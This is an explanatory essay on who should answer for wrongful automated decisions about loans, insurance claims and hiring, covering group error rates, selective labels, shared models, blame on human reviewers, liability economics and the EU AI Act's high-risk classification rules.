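| | North, group A | North, group B | South, group A | South, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 360 | 360 | 384 | 336 |
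| Would repay, refused | 40 | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| Would default, approved | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Would default, refused | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| False-refusal rate | 10% | 10% | 4% | 16% |

The false-refusal rate is the share of people who would have repaid that the lender turned away. Each lender makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so both are 85% accurate. They also approve the same number of good loans and the same number of bad ones, so they earn the same profit if all loans are the same size. Yet South is four times as likely to refuse a reliable borrower from group B as one from group A, and nothing in its accounts would prompt its managers to investigate.

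The usual American test for unequal selection would not detect it either. Under the four-fifths rule, regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. South approves 83.8% of group A and 74.2% of group B, a ratio of 0.89, so it passes.

Accountability for results therefore has to start with counting false refusals and false approvals separately for each group. The organisation must also keep tracking cases after the decision, because a rule loses accuracy as the population changes. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. Regulators or the organisation should publish the largest acceptable error rate and the largest acceptable gap between groups before the results come in. Otherwise, the organisation can pick whichever measure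 makes it look best. Setting these limits takes judgement, because if two groups default at different rates, any well-calibrated score will rate them differently, and equalising their false-refusal rates may mean accepting more defaults. Software can calculate that trade-off, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, but people have to decide how much of it to accept.

Auditors need to check results for each job, because overall figures can hide disparities. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about four million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored using online games. Overall, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes the four-fifths rule because the first rate is more than 80% of the second. When the researchers checked each job separately, about 11% of positions failed the test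 for Black applicants, and those positions had received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

Penalties matter as much as measurement. A fine has to cost an organisation more than it saves through wrongful refusals, and the organisation must be unable to opt out. Bommasani and colleagues report that New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which calls for bias audits, has had limited effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. A 2025 executive order has also made it unclear how far US federal agencies will pursue employers over unequal results alone.

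### What happened to the people who were refused

The table above includes figures that no real lender has. South would know that 35 of the 419 people in group A who received loans defaulted, or 8.4%, and that 35 of the 371 in group B did, or 9.4%. It would not know how the 210 people it refused would have behaved. Group B looks slightly riskier in South's own records, so its managers might even tighten the cut-off for group B, which they already treat worse.

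Outcomes are visible only for people whom an earlier decision let through, which researchers call the selective labels problem. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, a lender can compare approval rates directly because they don't depend on outcomes. It can't do the same with false-refusal rates, which depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. Research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing a credit model only on approved borrowers systematically misstates its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

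Lenders often use "reject inference", which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved from the records of approved ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions. They work only if approved and refused applicants with the same recorded facts would behave alike, and a loan officer may have refused an applicant because of something she said that wasn't recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) therefore estimates a range instead of a single figure. Without any assumptions, the range is wide. South refused 129 people in group B, so its false-refusal rate for that group could be anywhere from zero, if none of them would have repaid, to 28%, if all of them would have. For group A the range is zero to 17%, so the records alone can't show that South treats the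 groups differently.

The best remedy is to create the missing evidence. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that exact estimates are possible if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance and if, among applicants with the same recorded facts, acceptance is unrelated to how they turn out. A lender can meet these conditions by approving a random tenth of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. At South that means 21 loans, of which about 13 would go bad, and a lender would need many more to measure the gap between groups with any precision.

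Human decision-makers have the same blind spot. A recruiter never learns how the people she rejected would have performed, and her confidence may grow because she sees only her successes. The problem is therefore no reason to prefer her to a program, but it does weaken the case for judging decisions by measured results. How much it does so depends on the decision. An insurer can reopen a random sample of refused claims to find out what the policy covered, and a benefits office can recheck incomes, because those facts already exist. An employer can't check how a rejected applicant would have performed, since the applicant never did the job.

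### One model behind many refusals

Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, a reliable borrower who applies to all five has a one in 100,000 chance of being refused by all of them. If all five use the same model and cut-off on the same data, the chance is one in ten. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so auditing each lender separately would not reveal the difference.

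The pymetrics data show a milder version of this. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who applied for ten positions, the vendor's models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. They compared this with an earlier experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where the rate of rejection everywhere was close to chance. They then ran the pymetrics models on about 900 applicants to see how they would fare for jobs they hadn't applied for. Even the least successful were recommended by 11% of the models. But an applicant would need to try 25 positions to cut the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

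Using different language models may not do much to prevent the same applicants from being rejected everywhere, because the models tend to make similar judgements. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview when each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had picked interviewees at random.

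These figures count repeated refusals, which are not always errors. Even a perfect model would reject an unqualified applicant everywhere, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that even if every firm used the same algorithm, the effect on which candidates end up with jobs might be fairly benign. A shared model does not reduce the number of vacancies, and if it is better than the recruiters it replaces, more of those vacancies may go to suitable people. But according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), the philosophers Creel and Hellman hold that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair even if overall accuracy is high.

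The defence works for the labour market as a whole but much less well for someone like Kyle Behm, an American applicant who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. A supporter of judging by results can reply that somebody should count rejections per person as well as per employer. Usually only the vendor has the records to do this, so the vendor would have to share the accountability. One advantage of a shared model over a hundred prejudiced recruiters is that a single correction fixes it for every employer.

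### The person behind the average

Meehl knew that averages can miss the decisive fact about a person. His example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but this week has a broken leg. A clinician would take the leg into account, but it wouldn't appear in a table of past Fridays. Meehl proposed counting how often a clinician is right when she calls a case an exception, and ignoring her exceptions if the table is still more accurate. That is sensible advice on whether to let loan officers overrule a model. But it doesn't help a borrower whose bank froze her account by mistake if her loan officer can't overrule the model because his past exceptions usually turned out badly.

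A defender can fairly reply that human decision-makers wrong individuals too. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 100 out of every 1,000 reliable borrowers and a program wrongly refuses 60. Most of the 100 never knew that they had been unlucky in their officer. But the 60 may not all be among those 100. If an officer would have given 30 of them a loan, switching to the program helps 70 people and harms 30. The net gain of 40 is a good reason for the lender to switch, but it doesn't answer the complaint of the 30, who can truthfully say that they would have got a loan under the old system.

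The wrongly refused applicants, like Catherine Taylor, who lost her housing assistance, need someone to correct their own cases. They don't need the lender to go back to human decisions, which would mean refusing the other 70 again. The lender can also measure how well it corrects cases, by recording how many wrongful refusals it reverses and how long it takes. But it owes these applicants a correction even in a year when its error rates are within every published limit, and a fine paid to the state would not correct their cases.

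## The case for holding the organisation to account, not the reviewer

Someone whose insurance claim was wrongly refused needs to know who must put it right. Supporters of the third position think it should usually be the insurer rather than the handler who confirmed the refusal, even though her name is on the file. The insurer chose the model, set the score above which a claim counts as suspicious and decided how many files she must clear in an hour. It also keeps the money that automation saves. If she alone takes the blame, the insurer can replace her and change nothing else, and the next claimant will face the same model and hourly target.

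On this view, the organisation is accountable for a wrong decision whether or not a person signed it. It may still discipline a careless reviewer, but doing so doesn't determine what it owes the claimant.

### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for failures over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

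One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. They mishandled a recoverable stall, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in planes where pilots mostly watch the automation.

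In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The driver, who may have been watching a video, was also partly to blame. Uber settled with the victim's family and prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

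Blaming the operator can also leave a faulty system in use. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, in which ten sailors died. The notice showing which station was steering the ship was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then spent nearly half a billion dollars fitting a modified version of the same navigation system to its destroyers.

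Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and patients and their families sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and that investigators had months to find it before the story became public. A claims reviewer is in a worse position. She had the file open, so in hindsight it looks as though she could have caught the mistake, however little time she had. Elish studied whom the public blames after famous accidents, not legal liability, and a refused claim rarely makes the news. An office is more likely to blame the reviewer through a poor appraisal or a dismissal.

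### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The reviewer attracts blame partly because the other people involved are hard to identify. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a computer system, the most visible cause of a harm is often far from the decision that led to it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the idea to machine learning. One group frames the problem and collects the data, and another chooses the type of model. Developers train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they picked. Often they start from a general-purpose model that another company trained.

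Suppose a vendor's engineers competently train a fraud model on the data they have, which includes old files in which handlers wrongly rejected claims with handwritten receipts. The insurer's analyst chooses a cut-off that looked reasonable in tests, and a manager sets staffing levels before anyone knows how many claims the model will flag. A customer with a handwritten receipt then loses a valid claim, and each of these people can truthfully say the mistake began somewhere else.

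Nissenbaum also expected developers to excuse errors as inevitable bugs. Cooper and colleagues point out that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because a vendor that promises 94% accuracy can describe any error as one of the expected 6%. They think engineers can trace many harms to their source, but a claimant doesn't have to wait for them to do so. A society can decide in advance who will answer for a harm, and it may choose a party that didn't directly cause it, because that party has the money or can explain what happened.

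In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Matthias made a more radical argument. We hold people responsible for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. Nobody has that control over a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. If a lift that adapts to a building's traffic strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted it. Matthias concluded that nobody can justly be held responsible, morally or legally.

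He thinks that having an expert check the machine does not close this gap. Discussing software that diagnoses cancer in places without a specialist, he noted that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. Claims handling has a similar problem. A reviewer who redoes the whole assessment has control but removes most of the insurer's saving, while one who only glances at the result preserves the saving but has little control over what she signs.

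There is a real gap in who can be blamed, but a much smaller one in who must correct mistakes and pay for them. An insurer can't predict which claims its model will get wrong, but it can estimate how many. The law already makes employers pay for staff mistakes that no manager could have foreseen. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies may cite an AI agent's autonomy to escape liability, and quotes the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin, who argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care. Matthias himself allowed that a manufacturer might have to answer for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

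### What the reviewer is there to do

Whether a reviewer deserves blame also depends on why the organisation put her there. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine jobs a person in an automated process may have. The examples here apply them to a claims office.

| Job | In a claims office |
|---|---|
| Correcting | Noticing that the model misread an invoice |
| Resilience | Taking over when the system breaks down |
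| Justifying | Giving the claimant reasons |
| Dignity | Treating the claimant as a person rather than a data record |
| Accountability | Taking responsibility if the refusal was wrong |
| Standing in | Showing a regulator that somebody is checking |
| Friction | Slowing down the flow of refusals |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a human in employment |
| Interface | Helping the claimant deal with the system |

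One person can do several of these jobs, but being good at one doesn't make her capable of another. Crootof and colleagues think a reviewer may fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without them, she can be blamed for an error but can do little to prevent it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise finds that failures in these arrangements are often beyond the reviewer's control, and urges lawmakers not to scapegoat reviewers.

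Rules that require a reviewer can make this worse. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for, a claim that experiments on reviewers can test, and that the policies therefore give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a tool that people would otherwise reject by pointing to the official who will check each result, then blame that official when a bad result gets through.

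Green's examples show how an organisation can promote an algorithm while leaving responsibility for its errors with the staff who use it. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received, but told critics it was only a second opinion. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the force disciplined the detective and his commander. Yet the chief had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had put it into use.

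Green concedes that the detective could still have investigated properly, so he remains responsible even though the chief is too. But disciplining him did not reduce the error rate. Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval. This suits a benefits office better than a private insurer, which doesn't answer to voters, though a regulator could demand the same evidence from an insurer.

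### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply

Economists approach accountability by asking what each party will do if it has to pay for harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Suppose ten insurers of equal size use the same vendor's model. At each one, the model recommends 10,000 refusals a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer spends three minutes on each file and catches 200 of the errors, so 800 people are wrongly refused. For simplicity, assume that every error is eventually discovered and the insurer pays the claim late. The delay costs each of these claimants €1,000 in borrowing and missed bills, or €800,000 per insurer.

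The insurer and the vendor could each reduce this harm. The insurer could give the reviewer 12 minutes per file, which would raise the share of errors caught from 20% to 60%. That would take another 1,500 hours a year and cost €60,000 at €40 an hour. The vendor could repair a fault that causes half the wrong recommendations, at a cost of €200,000 a year, or €20,000 for each insurer that benefits. The table shows the yearly result at one insurer, depending on who has to compensate the claimants.

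| Who pays for the harm | What happens | Wrongful refusals | Cost of prevention | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Nothing changes | 800 | €0 | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| Insurer (deployer) | Longer reviews | 400 | €60,000 | €400,000 | €460,000 |
| Vendor | The repair | 400 | €20,000 | €400,000 | €420,000 |
| Insurer and vendor, half each | Both | 200 | €80,000 | €200,000 | €280,000 |

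Liability achieves least when it falls on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer at an insurer has €10,000 in savings and earns €35,000 a year. Claimants could win judgments for €800,000 against her and collect almost none of it. The insurer expects her to review 20 files an hour, but if she spent 12 minutes on each, she would finish five. She could lose her job for slowing down, while keeping up risks at most her savings, and only if someone sues. Even if she were willing to take longer, she couldn't fit the extra hours into her working year, and only the insurer can hire a colleague. She might protect herself by approving every claim, which is just as quick, but the insurer would then pay thousands of bad claims and soon notice.

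The vendor is the cheapest avoider here only because it has ten customers. With one customer, its repair would cost €200,000 and prevent the same 400 wrongful refusals that longer reviews prevent for €60,000. The cheapest avoider should not necessarily bear the whole cost, because if only the vendor pays, the insurer has no reason to give its reviewer more time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will do too little. It adds that the person who approves the last step is now often exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

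An insurer that bears the whole cost could still pay for its share of the repair, but only if it knows about the fault and the vendor agrees. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contracts limiting liability distance AI companies from the harm they cause and make it harder to see where a problem began.

The example also assumes that every mistake comes to light. If only one in ten wrongly refused claimants complains, the insurer expects to pay €80,000 with quick reviews and €40,000 with longer ones. Longer reviews would then save €40,000 but cost €60,000, so the insurer keeps the quick ones and never pays the other nine in every ten claimants. It would regain its original incentive to switch only if the claimants who complain recovered about ten times their loss, or if a regulator fined it for unreported cases. If longer reviews caught no more errors, making the insurer pay would compensate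 claimants but not improve the reviews.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes holding manufacturers and deployers liable without proof of fault because, among those whom liability can deter, they can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Liability does little to deter a reviewer who has no money to pay damages and an hourly target to meet. But the proposal covers only physical injuries, not refused loans or lost jobs.

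### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include those used to screen job applicants, score borrowers, decide who gets public benefits, and price life and health insurance. Systems that handle claims for spoiled food are not on the list.

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Before selling the system, the vendor must also assess its risks, document how it works, declare that it meets the rules and register it in an EU database.

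Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system in decisions about them. These articles put the duties on the organisations, not on the employee who reviews the output. The Act sets no minimum time for a review, but an employer that allows three minutes for a complicated file would struggle to show that its reviewer had the support she needed.

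An organisation still has these duties if it adds a reviewer. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

Under Article 25, an organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what a system is used for. Suppose an employer buys a general-purpose assistant for drafting emails, and a recruiter sets it up to score CVs and pass on the best 20. The vendor never sold the assistant as a hiring tool, and drafting emails is not high-risk, but screening applicants is. The employer therefore becomes the provider and takes on the vendor's duties as well as the deployer's. Data Protection Report notes that this can happen to a company that has done no development. An organisation also becomes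 the provider if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

This follows Calabresi's logic, since the employer chose the risky use and can avoid the risk by not screening CVs that way. But the employer must then document and test a system whose training data it has never seen, which it may be unable to do. The original vendor normally has to provide information and technical access, but not if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, as an AI company may do in its usage policy. An employer in that position should use a purpose-built product or leave the ranking to its recruiters.

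The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as CV screeners. From then, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. The fine goes to the state, and the Act gives a rejected applicant no right to damages.

### Whom the injured person can sue

European law has no special liability rules for AI decisions about people. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove their case, but it abandoned the plan in 2025. The proposal left out systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues point out that this gave companies a reason to claim a human was involved without saying what the human did. A new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, manufacturers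 must pay for damage caused by defects, even without proof that they were at fault. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone wrongly refused a loan must therefore rely on data protection law, equality law or ordinary national law.

No US federal statute divides liability for AI decisions. Apart from Colorado's rule for discrimination cases, people rely mainly on general law, which a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* has let job applicants use to pursue a vendor directly. Segal (2026) argues that American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, focuses too much on the person who exercised discretion at the end of a process and too little on whoever governs the system, including in algorithmic lending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still uncertain whether existing liability law can cope, partly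 because victims can rarely trace a harm to a particular design choice. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect the availability of insurance to inform how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

Courts can still treat reviewers fairly under existing rules. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that when a court divides fault for a task shared by a person and an AI system, it should ask whether the conditions allowed meaningful human judgement. If the records that would show this are missing, the court should consider who controlled the logging, because a reviewer can't produce a log that her employer chose not to keep.

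### Professionals who can refuse

Personal responsibility can also make a professional's refusal credible, a benefit that the crumple zone metaphor leaves out. A doctor who signs something she knows to be wrong can lose her licence, which would stop her practising for any employer. Her employer can't restore the licence, even if it pays her fine. A manager who presses her to sign therefore knows that she has more to lose by giving in than by refusing, and that any licensed replacement would have the same reason to refuse.

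Actuaries, who calculate insurers' risks, have extra protection in the United States. Each year a property insurer's appointed actuary signs an opinion on whether the company has set aside enough money to pay claims. The board can replace her, but the reporting rules of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners require the insurer to notify its state regulator within five business days. It must then disclose any disagreements with her over the previous two years.

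A professional who refuses to sign can prevent a wrongful decision from taking effect. Holding only the organisation to account provides no equivalent safeguard. A large company may treat damages as a running cost, and the people inside it can each assume that someone else is responsible. By the time a court orders the company to pay, the claimant may have lost her home.

This argument doesn't easily apply to most reviewers. Recruiters generally need no licence, and claims adjusters who do need one seldom have a professional body as strong as a doctor's. Professional liability can also push people to agree with the machine. Crootof and colleagues discuss the prediction by Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau that once diagnostic software performs well enough, following it will become the legal standard of care. A doctor who wrongly overruled it would then be liable, so her safest course would be to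 agree. And if an insurer gives a doctor hundreds of refusals to sign in a day, her licence only makes her signature look more reassuring.

Individual and organisational accountability work together when each party answers for what it controls. The reviewer should answer for the honesty and care of her own work, which includes refusing to sign a file she hasn't had time to read. The organisation should answer to the claimant for the result, even if the reviewer was careful, and should not be able to recover any money it pays from her unless she acted dishonestly. She also needs a way to report pressure outside her chain of command, as the actuary has. The two kinds of accountability conflict when the organisation sets a pace that makes careful work impossible and then disciplines her for missing an error.

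The organisation's liability also affects whether anyone listens to a reviewer. In the example of the ten insurers, suppose she reports that three minutes is too short for a review. Allowing longer reviews saves her employer €340,000 a year if it must compensate all the claimants, but costs it €60,000 if it has no such liability.

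## Whether preparing a decision can be kept apart from making it

The first position, which gives routine tasks to machines and leaves decisions about people to humans, assumes that software can prepare a case without partly deciding it. Copying a date from an invoice into a database is close to pure preparation. Sorting, flagging and summarising are harder to classify, because they affect which facts the person deciding sees and how long she spends on them.

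Suppose 600 people apply for a job and software ranks them by suitability. The recruiter has one afternoon, so she reads the top 40 applications carefully and invites eight people to an interview. She has made a decision about those 40 applicants but not about the other 560, who get the same rejection email as the 32 she read and turned down. She was free to read the rest, but at three minutes each that would have taken 28 hours.

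A flag can do harm before anyone looks at it. If a fraud model marks a claim for investigation, the claimant has to wait for her money, and that delay is itself an adverse decision. The flag also primes the investigator to look for fraud. Two mismatched dates might look like a typing error in an ordinary file but a sign of lying in a flagged one.

The effect of a summary is the hardest to see. Take the borrower who missed two payments because her bank froze her account by mistake. Page 23 of her loan file is a letter from the bank admitting the error. A language model condenses the file to an accurate half-page that gives her income, her debts and the two missed payments but leaves out the letter. The loan officer applies the lender's policy correctly and refuses the loan in his own name, but he would have approved it if he had seen the letter, so the omission determined the outcome.

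Clerks have long sorted and summarised files for their superiors, and few people doubted that the superiors made the decisions. A clerk could have left out the letter too. But one model may write every summary in the office, so if it tends to drop attachments, that affects every borrower who sent an explanation. And if the lender has used the time saved to give each officer more files, the officers can't easily go back to the originals.

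### The four exemptions in the EU's AI Act

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must meet at least one of four conditions. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its interpretation of these conditions, with examples, in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

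One condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as turning free text into structured data or finding duplicates. The Commission's example is software that scans visa files, converts them to text and puts the documents into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary". The software qualifies only if it doesn't hide documents, rank them by merit or label some as less useful than others. A "less useful" label gives the official an opinion about the case as well as the document.

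Another condition covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity. Such a system may polish a finished text, flag contradictions or link the text's conclusions to the evidence. It may not produce a substantially different answer or alter anyone's rights or economic position. The Commission notes that lawmakers deliberately wrote "improve" and not "review".

The condition on detecting patterns in past decisions lets software do the most. A program may compare an official's completed assessment with similar cases and report that it differs, and a person may then change the assessment. But the program can start only after the official has finished, and it must give information about the discrepancy as well as flag it. It can't propose an outcome for a case that is still undecided. Whoever reviews the discrepancy must also re-examine the evidence behind the original assessment.

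The last condition, for preparatory tasks, is the most relevant to the borrower's summary. Indexing, searching and linking documents can qualify if they happen before the assessment starts, whereas a narrow procedural task may also happen during it. Software that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidance can count as preparatory because that information is general, but not if it also evaluates the particular case or recommends an outcome. By this reasoning, a summary that picks out what matters for one borrower's credit risk probably doesn't qualify, even if it makes no recommendation.

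The Commission interprets all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. The vendor assesses its own system, but it must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the vendor, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

### When the exemptions don't apply

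A system on the high-risk list that profiles people can't use any of the exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health, finances or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them. A credit score does count as profiling, so a lender's vendor can't claim an exemption by arguing that the score only helps the loan officer prepare a decision. The exclusion also covers profiles of staff, so software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions could normally be exempt under the condition on patterns, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

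A vendor might try to stay exempt by dividing its product into small steps. One component extracts a borrower's income, another finds missed payments, a third compares her with past borrowers and a fourth writes up the results. Several of these look clerical on their own. Under the draft guidelines, they count as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and each component then loses any exemption it would have had alone. The Commission explicitly includes AI agents that work together. Allianz's Project Nemo has this structure, though it falls outside the high-risk list. A clerical component keeps its exemption only if it is separable from the rest and its output doesn't shape how anyone examines the individual case.

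A vendor also cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because the category depends on what the system is for. The vendor may cite the human's role only to show how little the software does, for example that it tidied the wording of an assessment a person had already completed. In its guidance on managing employees, the Commission says a system is "intended to make" a decision even if a manager formally makes it, provided the manager relies significantly on the system's output. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) accordingly advises employers to consider how much influence a system has.

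The vendor has to classify its system by intended purpose before selling it, when the system's actual influence is difficult to know. A summary that does no harm at a bank whose officers read the whole file may determine the outcome at one where they have four minutes. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance software company, reports that the law firm DLA Piper finds material influence especially hard to assess where a tool filters applications or supports decisions in large numbers. The guide also quotes two lawyers at another firm, Thompson Coburn, who would ask whether a system is "organizing the record, or shaping the judgment". That question works well for file converters and scoring models, but less well for the borrower's summary, which organizes the record and shapes the judgment at once.

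### Still a draft, and a later start

The Commission closed its consultation on the guidelines on 23 July 2026. Business groups complained that the draft left legal uncertainties and could put too many systems, including general-purpose AI, in the high-risk category, according to Borak's *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (2026). The Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), though it plans to do so by the end of the year. Even the final text won't be binding. The general part of the package, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

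*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, delayed the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring until 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that vendors could follow to show compliance. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one such standard for high-risk systems as published, with the rest still in development. The new date doesn't depend on when the others are ready.

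Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the deadline comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could buy a CV-ranking program in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties, as long as the vendor didn't significantly change its design.

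### One recruitment pipeline

Suppose the job with 600 applicants is for an in-house lawyer. The employer can use AI from the job description to the final checks, and the European Commission gives examples for almost every stage. The table pairs each clerical use with a similar one that counts as high-risk.

| Stage | Exempt or outside the rules | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | Writing it from the recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications | Working out the required qualifications from a general description of the job, then assessing CVs against them |
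| Advertising | Placing the advert on a legal news site that anyone can visit | Choosing which social media users see it from data about them |
| Applications | Converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories | Scoring each applicant's suitability |
| Credentials | Confirming bar membership with the official register | Rating an applicant's risk from her finances, work history and online activity |
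| Interviews | Finding a time and noting a request for a sign language interpreter | Scoring recorded answers to decide who gets an interview |
| Audit | Checking anonymised past decisions for bias | Profiling the recruiters who made those decisions |

For the job description, the recruiter might list the tasks and ask for bar membership and experience of insurance disputes. Software that only turns her list into readable text performs a narrow procedural task, because she has already chosen the requirements. But if she types "lawyer for our claims department" and the software generates the qualifications itself, the Commission would not exempt it, even if it didn't also assess CVs. If the software adds eight years' experience, a good lawyer with seven may never apply, so she won't receive a rejection and no record will show that the requirement put her off. The Commission also warns that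 drafting descriptions from biased data, such as past recruitment patterns, can increase the risk of discrimination.

Converting 600 lawyers' CVs into the same format does not evaluate the applicants, but scoring their suitability does. The score counts as high-risk even if recruiters may overrule it, because they use it as a main input. The Commission regards analysis and filtering as a continuum, so an analysis that influences who reaches the next stage is in practice a filter.

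Two of the Commission's examples are hard to distinguish. A program that organises the contents of CVs into a database for recruiters to search is exempt. A program that searches CVs for criteria the recruiter has set, such as years of experience, and returns a shortlist is high-risk. But a recruiter who types "insurance disputes" into the exempt database also gets a list, and she may never look at anyone who isn't on it. She chooses the criteria in both cases, so that choice doesn't explain why only the database search would count as her own filtering. The draft is also inconsistent about which exemption covers the database, because it calls the database's work a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks.

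Even file conversion can exclude someone. If the converter can't handle CVs laid out in two columns, it might lose the work history of 18 of the 600 lawyers. A search for insurance experience won't find them, although nobody has scored or rejected them. To correct this clerical error, the software can list the files it failed to read, and a person can enter them by hand. An employer that doesn't ask for such a list won't know that the 18 are missing.

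Whether software is high-risk also depends on how the employer buys it. If a vendor supplies the converter, database and scoring model as parts of one system for choosing applicants, the combined system is high-risk. An interview scheduler bought separately isn't high-risk as long as it only matches calendars. But if it offers the earliest slots to applicants with the highest scores, and the employer stops interviewing once it finds someone suitable, the scheduler affects who gets the job.

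### The tests in California and Colorado

California and Colorado apply their tests to how an organisation uses the technology, rather than relying mainly on the vendor's intended purpose. They differ on whether human review exempts a decision from the rules.

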